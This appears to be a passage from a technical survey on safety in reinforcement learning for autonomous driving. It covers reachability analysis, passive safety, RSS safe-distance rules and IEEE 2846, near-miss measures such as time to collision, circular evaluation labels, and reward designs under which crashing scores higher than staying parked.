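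The order of "there is" and "for every" matters. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, describe their safe set as the complement of the tube, but their formula defines it as the states where one control works against every disturbance. Suppose a dog in the road may run left or right, and a car can pass on either side but must choose before the dog moves. For each direction the dog might run, some steering input avoids it, so the state is outside the tube as written above. But no single input works for both directions, so the state is also outside their safe set, which therefore isn't the tube's complement. Real cars steer as events unfold, and the usual remedy is to treat the problem as a game in which each side responds to what the other has done so far.

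### Forty metres from a stopped car

A car moving at 20 m/s is 40 metres behind a stopped car and can only brake. It needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop from speed $v$ with deceleration $a$.

| | Braking at 8 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 25 m | 50 m |
| Result | Stops with 15 m to spare | Needs 10 m more than it has |
| Speed on reaching the stopped car | Never reaches it | 8.9 m/s |
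| Highest recoverable speed at 40 m | 25.3 m/s | 17.9 m/s |

Both columns have the same position, speed and time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, here two seconds. The state is recoverable on the better surface, where the car can wait another 0.75 seconds before it brakes. It is unrecoverable on the worse surface, where the car had to start braking by the time the gap was 50 metres. If it keeps its speed until 40 metres and then brakes fully, contact follows about 3.3 seconds after that last chance, or 33 steps at ten steps a second. Training with a penalty at contact has to link that penalty to actions taken as many as 33 steps earlier.

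Whether a state is recoverable also depends on which actions the designer allows. Suppose the car on the slippery surface can swerve into an empty lane, with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². By a rough calculation, it moves two metres sideways in one second while travelling 20 metres forwards, and needs about another 20 metres to straighten out. That just about fits in 40 metres, so the state may be recoverable after all.

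### A number for every state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the yes-or-no question with a number. The designer first chooses a margin $l(x)$ for each state, such as the gap to the nearest obstacle, which is positive outside $F$ and negative inside it. Any future course of events has a worst moment, when the margin is smallest. The car steers and brakes to make that smallest margin as large as possible, while the disturbance makes it as small as possible. The value of a state is the smallest margin that results when both sides play as well as they can. Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021), in *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, write this, here with a single disturbance, as

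$$V(x) = \inf_{d}\ \sup_{u}\ \inf_{t \ge 0}\ l(x(t)),$$

where $\inf$ takes the smallest value and $\sup$ the largest. In the braking example the value is 15 metres on the better surface. On the worse one it is −10 metres, if the calculation lets the car run on through the obstacle until it stops.

In continuous time $V$ solves a partial differential equation, which gives the method its name. With discrete steps the calculation is easier to follow. It starts with $V_0 = l$ and repeats

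$$V_{k+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\,l(x),\ \max_u \min_d V_k(x')\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. A state's value is therefore its present margin or the best value it can be sure of one step later, whichever is smaller. After $k$ rounds, the states with negative values are those from which the disturbance can force a failure within $k$ steps. The sign is a matter of convention. *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios* (2021) also marks the tube by negative values, whereas Jiang and colleagues mark it by positive ones.

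Exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. With six variables and 100 grid points for each, the table has a trillion entries. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate the value, but approximation errors can misplace the boundary between states where failure is avoidable and states where it isn't.

Sue and colleagues learn such a boundary with standard Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action. Their safety reward gives at most 1 for each step outside the unsafe region, and more the further away the system is. Entering the region at step $t$ carries a penalty of $1/(\gamma^t(1-\gamma))$, which grows over time exactly fast enough to cancel the discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is worth at least 100 points when discounted back to any earlier step, and the rewards for the safe steps before entry always total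 less than that. States from which failure is unavoidable therefore get negative values and safe states get positive ones, so a filter can replace any action with a negative value.

That holds when the values are learned perfectly. In practice, Sue and colleagues raised the threshold to make the filter more cautious. For a simulated car that had to drive around a forbidden circle, they set it at 67.38 after a parameter search. With that threshold, the filter had the highest return among the methods that completed every test episode without a violation.

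### Why the whole tube, and on what assumptions

An agent inside the tube can't guarantee that it will stay out of $F$, because a disturbance may carry it there whatever it does. Outside an infinite-horizon tube, the agent always has an action that keeps it outside, because otherwise its state would be in the tube. Staying outside the tube is therefore necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the agent avoids $F$. The agent can take any action until it reaches the tube's boundary.

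The argument is about guarantees, though, and a state in the tube leads to failure under the worst disturbance, which may almost never occur. A designer who accepts a 5% chance of failure could reasonably let the agent cross parts of the tube. An agent already inside the tube can also still reduce the damage. On the slippery surface, full braking cuts the impact speed from 20 to 8.9 m/s and the kinetic energy to a fifth, but a cost of 1 everywhere in the tube would give the agent no reason to brake.

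The guarantee depends on the designer knowing the dynamics. Software designed for 8 m/s² of braking would calculate 15 metres of spare room on the road where the car has 10 metres less than it needs to stop. Designing for 4 m/s² everywhere is safer, but the car must then keep 50 metres clear on a road where 25 would be enough.

It also assumes a long enough horizon. After two seconds of full braking on the slippery road, the car has covered 32 of its 40 metres. Contact comes after 2.8 seconds, so a three-second tube includes this state but a two-second tube leaves it out. Jiang and colleagues point out that the tube grows with the horizon, and suggest a horizon that covers the whole manoeuvre needed to avoid the hazard.

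A car facing a fixed obstacle only needs to be checked for collisions until it can stop, but an aeroplane cannot stop in flight. In *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles*, Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024) instead check whether the aircraft can fly one full circle without a collision, since it could then repeat that circle indefinitely. Their planner accepts only routes that begin and end in such a circle, and they flew one of these routes through a steep valley in the Swiss Alps. The method ignores safe routes that never repeat, so it may reject some safe states.

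Lim and colleagues require the aircraft to stay between 50 and 120 metres from the terrain, in line with European rules, and count any state outside this band as a collision. An aircraft that could escape a narrowing valley only by climbing to 130 metres is therefore in an inevitable collision state, even though it can avoid touching anything.

Moving obstacles make it much harder to ensure safety over an infinite horizon. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* states that this is not possible in general, but achieves it in two special cases.

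### When other drivers may do anything

The remaining assumption is a limit on how others behave. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012), in *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, consider an object with a known top speed and unknown intentions. The object could be anywhere in a disc that grows with time. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 3 metres after one second and within 180 metres after a minute. Eventually the disc covers the whole area, and no path stays collision-free forever. Every state is then an inevitable collision state, so the robot can no longer choose its actions by avoiding such states.

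Bahati and colleagues study a car that has to stay between two others in a lane. If only the driver in front may act as an adversary, there are states from which the car can guarantee to avoid a collision. There are no such states if the driver behind may also act as one, even though the car can brake and accelerate at up to 2 units and the others are limited to 1.5.

Suppose three cars are driving in a line at the same speed, and the free road in front of and behind the middle car totals 60 metres. If the front car brakes at 1.5 m/s² and the rear car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², they approach each other with a relative acceleration of 3 m/s², and the free road is gone in about 6.3 seconds. The middle car can choose which of the two it collides with, but it can't avoid a collision.

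Bahati and colleagues then limit the rear adversary with a standard model of how people follow other cars. The model sets the driver's acceleration from speed and distance, so the adversary chooses only the reaction time. The safe set is no longer empty, and because the car's abilities are unchanged, the extra safety comes entirely from the assumption about the driver behind. Bahati and colleagues acknowledge that the model will not capture everyone's behaviour all the time. Their short report describes work in progress and tests only one setting.

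Real drivers seldom try to cause a crash, and *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) objects that interactions between road users are generally not a game of pursuit and evasion. A simpler method is to calculate everywhere another vehicle could reach and keep the car out of that whole area. This is even more restrictive than the tube, because it doesn't account for the car's ability to react along the way.

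*Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) notes that assuming other drivers obey traffic law shrinks the regions forbidden to a planner, but the planner can then guarantee only that it will not be at fault in a collision, not that it will avoid one. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* estimates the probability of collision, because a robot that avoids every inevitable collision state in a crowd has to stop and wait too often. The robot can move through the crowd if its designer accepts some chance of collision.

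### At rest before contact

Bouraine and colleagues guarantee that if a collision happens, the robot will already be standing still. They call this passive motion safety, and they chose it because they prefer to "guarantee less than guarantee nothing". A braking inevitable collision state is one where the robot will hit something before it stops, whichever braking path it takes. A passively safe robot avoids all such states.

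This redefines failure as contact while the robot is moving, which resolves two difficulties. The robot needs to look ahead only until it has stopped, so the horizon is finite. The growing disc can eventually cover everything, provided that the robot is at rest by then. The robot needs to know only how quickly it can brake and a top speed for everything else. It treats unseen areas as if they might contain something moving at that speed.

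The cost is partly in speed. To be at rest before meeting something that approaches at speed $w$ from a distance $g$, a car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} + \frac{wv}{a} \le g.$$

If a van parked ten metres ahead might hide a child who could run towards the car at 3 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² must travel no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h) to be able to stop in time. The limit would be 12.6 m/s for a stationary post, and 6.4 m/s for the child on the slippery surface. A careful driver might accept these limits.

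Passive safety is harder to achieve with oncoming traffic. Suppose vehicles pass one metre to the side and can move at 20 m/s in any direction, with no limit on how quickly they turn. One of them could reach the car in 0.05 seconds. To be at rest by then, the car must already have slowed to 0.4 m/s, so it would have to nearly stop for every oncoming vehicle. Bouraine and colleagues allow tighter models, for example with a limit on acceleration, which would let the car drive faster. But the guarantee then fails if a vehicle turns more sharply than the model permits.

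Passive safety also doesn't protect a stopped robot from being hit. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway satisfies the rule even if a lorry is about to hit it from behind. Bouraine and colleagues answer that no collisions would occur if every moving object followed the rule. That is true, but it doesn't protect the first car to adopt it. Some machines also can't stop safely. Lim and colleagues' aircraft would fall, and a humanoid may topple if it freezes mid-stride.

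### Looking one step ahead

A test that needs much less computation checks only whether an action could cause a failure in the next step. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses this test to keep a trained policy safe on an old task while it learns a new one. It labels an action unsafe if the action has any chance of leading directly to an unsafe state. The policy is safe if it never picks an action with this label.

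In the braking example, this test warns far too late. At 40 metres and 20 m/s, no action causes contact within a tenth of a second, so even full throttle passes. If the car keeps its speed, the test first distinguishes between actions at about two metres. Coasting covers 2 metres in the next step and full braking on the slippery surface covers 1.98, so at a gap between those figures braking counts as safe and coasting doesn't, though both end in a crash. Below 1.98 metres, the test finds no safe action.

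Anisimov and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every state with an unsafe action also has a safe one. An agent outside the failure set can therefore always stay outside it, so the tube is the same as the failure set and looking one step ahead is enough to avoid failure.

The method was tested in small grids. In one of them, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses ice with holes in it, and an agent beside a hole can still avoid it by stepping another way. After learning a second layout, policies trained with the method still chose safely in every critical state of the first layout in all ten runs. Policies retrained without restrictions chose safely in 88% of those states on average, and only 10% of their episodes were safe. In a second grid, with poisoned apples, unrestricted retraining left unsafe choices in some critical states, but every episode was safe because the agent never reached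 those states.

A car's momentum can make failure unavoidable before it happens, so a one-step test that only checks whether an action may lead into the failure set is not enough. Engineers can fix the test by labelling an action unsafe if it may lead into the tube, the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided. The check takes no more computation than before, but computing the tube first requires a model of the car or a large amount of data.

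### Places with no way back

An agent can also get stuck without hitting anything. A delivery robot that can walk down stairs but not up them is undamaged at the bottom and may stand there indefinitely without falling. It is in the safe set, but its owner has to fetch it. During training, getting stuck ends the robot's practice, just as a broken leg would.

Moldovan and Abbeel's condition deals with this by requiring that the agent can return. With a starting state $s_0$ and a required probability $q$, a designer could write the condition for a state $s$ as

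$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{P}_{\pi}\big(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ again} \mid s\big) \ge q.$$

With $q = 0.95$, the robot is allowed to go down a ramp that it can climb 98% of the time, but not down the stairs. Hans and colleagues' backup policy, which led their turbine back to known states, serves a similar purpose.

A designer who requires returnability doesn't have to list the disasters to avoid. The condition rules out wrecking a car, for example, because a wrecked car can't drive home. But it doesn't rule out harm that leaves the agent able to move, so a car that injures a cyclist and then drives back to its garage still satisfies it. The condition can also forbid the task itself, because a courier robot that has delivered a parcel can't return to the state in which it was carrying it. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the state must be restored, which might include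 the robot's position and battery charge but not its cargo.

### A learned value as the cost

Jiang and colleagues use the reachability value in reinforcement learning for a car that meets an obstacle on a slippery road. The car is in their failure set if its outline overlaps the obstacle's, or if its sideways motion and rotation leave the range in which its handling is stable. They model both outlines as rectangles five metres by three, which are wider than an ordinary car and so add a safety margin.

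Five professional drivers made more than 300 avoidance runs in a Changan Deepal SL03, a production car. A network learned the value of each state from these recordings, which were mirrored and shifted to make about 4.4 million samples. The region from which it classified failure as unavoidable extended further ahead of the obstacle as the speed rose from 10 to 15 m/s, as theory predicts. The cost was zero for states the network classified as safe, and rose to 1 with the predicted violation. The policy was then trained in simulation under a limit on the expected discounted cost. It controlled only the steering, while a separate controller held the speed.

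Jiang and colleagues compared this method with two variants. One replaced the learned value with the current margin, so the cost no longer reflected future states. The other kept the learned value but used a simpler rule to adjust the weight on the cost. A run counted as reaching the goal only if the car passed the obstacle and got to a point beyond it without leaving the road or turning too far.

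| Over ten random seeds | Full method | Cost without lookahead | Simpler price rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Runs that reached the goal | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Worst learned value (above 0 is unsafe) | −0.019 | −0.001 | −0.017 |
| Average steering angle (radians) | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.115 |

Looking ahead made no difference to the collision count. The methods differed only on the stricter measure, and that difference is uncertain. If each seed counts as one run, two equally good methods would show a gap of ten successes to seven by chance in about one comparison in five. The failure set also doesn't include the edge of the road, so a car could run off the road and still count as collision-free. The worst learned value isn't an independent test, because the full method was trained to keep that value low.

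The learned value is also less strict than the definition it approximates. The definition assumes the worst disturbance at each step, but the training used whatever next state the recorded car had reached. Discounting makes the value less strict still. Suppose failure is certain in $k$ steps, and the margin is −1 at every step before failure and +1 at failure, in Jiang and colleagues' sign convention. With their discount of 0.99, the value is $2 \times 0.99^k - 1$. This drops below zero at $k = 69$, so the network would class a certain failure 69 or more steps ahead as safe.

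The real-car test began at about 15 m/s with electronic stability control off. The friction coefficient was about 0.3, roughly that of packed snow, so stopping by braking alone would have taken about 38 metres. The learned policy and a conventional planner both steered round the obstacle, but the policy did so more smoothly, with a peak sideways speed of 0.67 m/s against the planner's 1.24 and a peak steering angle of 5 degrees against 11. Jiang and colleagues did not run the version without lookahead on the car, so this comparison can't show how much the reachability value contributed. The obstacle also stood still, so the test did not cover the method's hardest assumption, which concerns other drivers.

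## Near misses, safe distances and blame

Collisions are too rare to be the main measure of how safely a car drives. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the rate of fatal accidents among human drivers in the United States at one per million hours, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. They want driverless cars to be a thousand times safer, and estimate that a developer would have to drive 30 billion miles to show it. Showing it with 95% confidence would take about three times as many miles, even if no one died. The developer would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

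Collisions are easy to produce in a simulator, but they are still a poor training signal. The penalty comes late, up to 33 steps after the last chance to stop in the braking example above, and it doesn't distinguish a near miss from a pass at a safe distance. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took one collision from a dataset and shifted the car's path sideways in small steps. A score based on overlapping outlines fell from 1 to 0 between two paths 2 centimetres apart.

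Developers also count near misses, events without contact that are dangerous by some stated measure. Near misses are more frequent than collisions and give the agent earlier feedback, but they are useful only if they correlate with real collisions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that disengagements, where a safety driver takes over from the software, correlate with collisions in rare, difficult cases. The same doubt applies to any substitute for a collision.

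### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

Time to collision is the time left before contact if everyone keeps their present speed and path. For a car at speed $v_r$ behind another at speed $v_f$, with a gap $g$ between them, it is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{g}{v_r - v_f} \quad \text{if } v_r > v_f,$$

and infinite if the gap isn't closing. *HERMES* (2026), which predicts traffic conflicts at junctions with signals, traces the measure to Hayward in 1972.

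Time to collision can miss danger. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s, one five metres behind the other, have an infinite time to collision, so by this measure they are safer than a car closing at 10 m/s on another 200 metres ahead, which has a time to collision of 20 seconds. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind does the same half a second later, the cars touch 1.5 seconds after the front car starts to brake. The measure can also raise false alarms. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 45 metres from a stationary queue, has a time to collision of three seconds, but gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough to stop it.

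Post-encroachment time applies to paths that cross. It is the time between one road user leaving the conflict point and another arriving there:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second arrives}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}.$$

*HERMES* credits post-encroachment time to Cooper in 1984. It is calculated from what happened rather than from a prediction, so it errs in a different way. If a car brakes violently, stops one metre from a pedestrian, waits, and drives over the spot five seconds after she has left it, the post-encroachment time is five seconds, the same as for a driver who slowed gently from far away. A pedestrian who waits for a van to pass and steps out one second behind it gets a value of one second, though she was never in danger. The value isn't known until the second road user arrives, so a filter that has to act before then can only use a prediction of it.

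Measurement adds further error. *HERMES* cites a 2026 finding that automatically derived post-encroachment times were generally more robust than times to collision, but that both were less reliable than values from ground-truth trajectories. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) makes the more basic objection that such scores mainly reflect the assumptions built into them and that nobody has calibrated them directly against observed collisions.

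### A safe distance for a car that may brake

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, replaces the assumption of constant speed with a worst case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, developed it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care to avoid harming others. They start from five rules: a driver shouldn't hit anyone from behind, shouldn't cut in recklessly, should treat right of way as something others give, should take care where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another.

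For the first rule, suppose that the car in front may suddenly brake at up to $b_{\max}$. The car behind takes a response time $\rho$ to react, during which it may accelerate at up to $a$, and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it stops. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

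The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car needs to stop.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, while the lead car brakes at 8 m/s². If the follower then brakes at 4 m/s², the gap must be $10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25$, or about 40 metres. The last column of this table repeats the calculation for a lead car that can brake at 10 m/s².

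| Follower's minimum braking | Safe gap, lead car brakes at 8 m/s² | Safe gap, lead car brakes at 10 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 45.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 27.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 17.8 m |

Whether a state counts as unsafe depends on the parameters. In the same traffic, a car following at 30 metres is in an unsafe state at every step under the parameters in the first row, and at no step under those in the other two.

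The designer can't pick $b_{\min}$ freely, because the car must be able to brake that hard when necessary. If the designer assumes 6 m/s² and the car keeps a 22-metre gap, but worn tyres allow only 4 m/s², the car hits the stopped lead car at about 12 m/s. Raising $b_{\max}$ allows for harder braking by the lead car but lengthens every gap. If $b_{\max}$ were infinite, the follower would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which defends RSS, describes them as striking a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) similarly argues that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

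### The proper response

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than $d_{\min}$. This happens well before a collision becomes inevitable, since the follower can still stop even in the worst case. Once the situation becomes dangerous, the follower may accelerate at no more than $a$ for $\rho$ seconds and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again. A car that has stopped too close to another must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than $b_{\max}$.

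The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions proceeds step by step in time. The gap must become dangerous before the cars can touch. At that moment it equals $d_{\min}$, which by definition is just enough for the proper response to work. The follower therefore either returns to a safe gap or stops without contact, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes dangerous. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also proved that no collisions occur in this lengthwise case, using a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

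Sideways movement works in much the same way. Two cars collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the response depends on which gap became unsafe last. If two cars are side by side and one drifts towards the other, it has to stop drifting. If one is catching up with the other in the same lane, the rear car has to brake. Each pair of cars gives a separate limit on acceleration, so a car can meet all its limits by obeying the strictest one.

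Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a car which follows the rules never causes a crash, and that there would be no crashes if every road user followed them. Both conclusions depend on the parameters being right. They also concern only the planning of movements, so the proof doesn't cover a crash that happens because the car failed to see the lorry in front.

### From "not to blame" to "safe"

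Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a crossing with a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car can drive as if she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out when the car is too close to stop and it hits her, the car "is not responsible". They infer that the car can drive at normal speed without taking precautions against her stepping out.

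One objection to judging collisions by blame is that the person hit is just as badly hurt whoever was at fault. The defence of RSS is that no car on the road can rule out every collision, and that a developer who insisted on it would have to leave the car parked. This is a good reason to permit some collisions, but it doesn't show that the permitted ones are as few or as mild as they could be. RSS treats the car as blameless whether it passes the crossing at 14 m/s or 10 m/s, although it would have about half the kinetic energy at the lower speed.

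The fifth rule is a second answer, because it requires a car to make up for other people's mistakes where it can. Suppose the lead car in the example hits a stationary lorry and stops dead. This breaks the assumption about its braking, so the proof no longer applies. A follower 40.4 metres behind that brakes at only 4 m/s² hits it at about 14 m/s. The fifth rule requires the follower to brake harder if that would avoid the crash, and at 8 m/s² it stops with about 2.5 metres to spare. But a follower at 22 metres, which is a safe distance in the second row of the table, hits the wreck at about 16 m/s even if it brakes at 8 m/s², though it has followed every rule and isn't to blame.

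Under the fifth rule, an evasive manoeuvre must not break the proper response towards any other road user. The car therefore may not swerve towards a neighbour who is already too close at the side, even if the neighbour would probably make room and the alternative is to hit a child. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rule this way because it makes one crash less likely to lead to another, but it puts avoiding blame for a second collision ahead of reducing the expected harm.

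Penalizing only at-fault collisions also gives a trained policy the wrong incentive. Suppose two cars each drive a million kilometres. The first often brakes hard for plastic bags and is rear-ended twelve times by drivers following too closely. The second brakes smoothly, is rear-ended twice by such drivers, and causes one collision itself. Most people would rather share the road with the second car, even though it is the only one with an at-fault collision. The penalty would not discourage the hard braking that led to the first car's twelve collisions. Developers who report at-fault collisions can avoid hiding this difference by reporting total collisions too.

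### What IEEE 2846 asks

IEEE 2846, a standard published in April 2022 by the engineering association IEEE, covers the assumptions that models like RSS make about other people. IEEE (2022), in its overview of the standard, describes a minimum set of assumptions about "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which it defines as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For each scenario, the standard lists the quantities that a safety model must bound. When one car follows another, the model must bound how hard the car ahead may brake. For a pedestrian in the road, it must bound the pedestrian's speed, how fast they may change direction and their response time.

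The standard gives these bounds as symbols without setting their values, and it has no pass mark for any scenario. According to the IEEE working group's web page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that regulators or manufacturers have to refine the assumptions, and that the standard doesn't settle how those assumptions should depend on where the car is meant to drive. IEEE has since published a separate guide, IEEE 3321, that describes ways to find values.

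Those values vary widely. IEEE's overview cites a German rule under which the vehicle ahead can be assumed to brake at no more than 10 m/s². It lists top pedestrian speeds from 1.8 m/s for walkers in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for a runner crossing a junction, which is about as fast as a world-record sprinter.

Recorded traffic doesn't settle which bounds to use. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, applied the standard's method to almost three hours of drone recordings from a university campus in Aachen, taking the largest value in each scenario as the bound. In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the lead vehicle never braked harder than about 2 m/s².

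With that bound, the RSS formula would give a safe gap of zero for the two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with the follower braking at 4 m/s². The formula's derivation assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the lead car, which isn't true here, and a direct calculation gives about 1.5 metres. Driving that close at this speed would be reckless. The largest value in the recordings is a poor guide to what is foreseeable because the sample is small, campus traffic is slow, and evidently no lead vehicle made an emergency stop.

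### Near misses in reinforcement learning

Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, use time to collision as a cost. They train several connected cars at once to merge from a slip road into traffic that includes human drivers. In simplified form, the cost for each car at each step is

$$c = w_{\text{col}}\,\mathbb{I}(\text{collision}) + w_{\text{TTC}}\sum_{q} \frac{w_q}{\min(\text{TTC}_q,\, T_m)},$$

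where the sum covers the nearest vehicles in front and behind if the gap to them is closing. The $w$ terms are weights and $T_m$ caps the time to collision. Halving the time to collision from four seconds to two doubles that part of the cost, as long as both are below the cap. The expected discounted total for each car has to stay under a limit.

As described above, this time-to-collision cost is zero for a car that tailgates at the same speed as the vehicle in front. Teng and colleagues penalize tailgating through the reward, which falls when the distance to the vehicle in front is short for the car's speed. The agent can therefore accept some tailgating in exchange for speed, but the limit on the cost still applies when it closes in on another car. The cost also has a term for the vehicle behind, which rises when that vehicle approaches and so discourages the agent from merging in front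 of faster traffic.

In dense simulated traffic, the method's crash rate was 56% lower than the best competing method's, and its success rate was 66% higher. These are relative figures, so the first could mean 9% instead of 20%, or 0.9% instead of 2%. They don't isolate the effect of the cost, because the method also estimates which cars influence each other and who is responsible for the risk. Teng and colleagues define responsibility as the extra risk of a very bad outcome compared with a safe reference policy. A car can therefore be responsible without breaking any distance rule, but whether it is depends on which reference policy is chosen.

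*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a controller whose cost is zero until the predicted time to collision falls below a threshold, then rises as that time gets shorter. This avoids penalizing a car for slowly approaching a vehicle far ahead, but someone has to choose the threshold.

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, doubt that distance alone is enough to judge danger. A pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping off it may be equally far away but call for different responses. During training, they use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to assess the danger in a scene and contribute to the reward. In the CARLA driving simulator, collision severity was 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest rival method that used such a model. Collision rates stayed low even when they removed the explicit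 penalty for crashing. An agent can therefore learn from danger signals that don't depend on contact, though here the signal was a model's assessment rather than a time or a distance.

The same measures can also be used to filter a policy's actions. If a policy's chosen action is to accelerate at a gap of 30 metres, an RSS filter with the first row's parameters overrides it, while one with the second row's parameters does not. Reports of such filters in realistic simulators are recent. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that tested filters in CARLA, claims to be the first to use them there for avoiding collisions. One of its designs accounts for delayed observations, which matters because a gap that was safe half a second ago may no longer be safe.

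### When the test supplies its own answers

Researchers check a near-miss measure by comparing it with actual collisions, so they need a dataset that records collisions independently of the measure. Luo and colleagues used DeepAccident, which includes collision labels, and Bench2Drive, for which they had to create them. They labelled a collision in Bench2Drive whenever the three-dimensional boxes around two road users overlapped.

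Each measure is scored on how well it separates collisions from other events. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen collision gets a higher danger rating than a randomly chosen event without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | DeepAccident's own labels | Bench2Drive, labels from the overlap test |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | 0.529 | 0.662 |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.667 | not reported |
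| Time to collision, projected forward | 0.685 | not reported |
| GSSM, learned from normal spacing | 0.567 | 0.817 |
| Lu and colleagues, learned from time to collision | 0.662 | 0.990 |
| FutureRisk, the study's own measure | 0.793 | 0.827 |

Lu and colleagues' method takes time to collision as an input, and the labels come from a time-to-collision test, so its score of 0.990 doesn't show that it detects collisions almost perfectly. If the test misses a scrape, the method can miss it too and still get a perfect score. Luo and colleagues mark the figure as circular. Some of the rise from 0.662 may be because Bench2Drive is easier, since GSSM also gained 0.25 and Luo and colleagues don't mark its score as circular.

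The overlap test can miss collisions and also detect them where there were none. It found no overlap in any of the 41 frames of one DeepAccident collision, but found one in 286 of the 6,630 events that the dataset labels as collision-free.

FutureRisk has a milder form of the same problem. Luo and colleagues trained it on a target they calculated with the overlap test, so its 0.827 on Bench2Drive partly reflects how well it matches its own training signal. The 0.793 on DeepAccident is better evidence, and they base their claims about collisions on it. RSS's 0.529 is poor for a crash predictor, but RSS was designed to identify when a car must respond, and most of those situations end without contact.

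Luo and colleagues also retrained FutureRisk without its near-miss labels, which mark the first collision or moment of unusually hard braking or swerving. Agreement with real collisions rose slightly, from 0.793 to 0.821. But among events without a collision, the correlation between the score and the hardest braking or swerving fell from 0.276 to 0.082. The near-miss labels therefore seem to make the score better at ranking near misses but slightly worse at recognising crashes. This comparison is partly circular, because the labels and the ranking come from the same record of braking and swerving.

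## The price of a collision in the reward

Many driving rewards subtract points for a collision, but the agent can earn those points back in other ways. A 2019 reward for driving through a roundabout gave the car up to 5 points for its speed every tenth of a second and subtracted 10 points for a collision. At the maximum speed reward, the car could make up for a collision in two tenths of a second.

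A penalty for each passing moment can make crashing the higher-scoring choice, just as it favoured falling for the robot on the stairs. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle, which can lose more reward by waiting a long time than by colliding. The roundabout reward subtracted 1 point per second, up to a limit of 50 seconds. Waiting out the limit therefore lost 50 points, compared with about 10 for driving into the obstacle.

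### Nine rewards and a parked car

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the roundabout reward, among many others, in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including all those they found at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in depth. Only one fully described its reward, discount, termination rule and step length, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

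"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" estimates the total reward that each of ten reward functions would give in three cases: the car reaches its destination, it drives well until it crashes halfway, or it stays parked. The paper could not test one of the ten because collisions seemed to be impossible in its task. Seven of the other nine gave the crash a higher total than staying parked.

| Task | Penalty for a collision | Crashes halfway | Stays parked | Arrives |
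|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving, original CARLA reward | 0.00002 for total damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving from camera images | 100 for a vehicle or person, 50 for other objects | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Town driving with traffic lights | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
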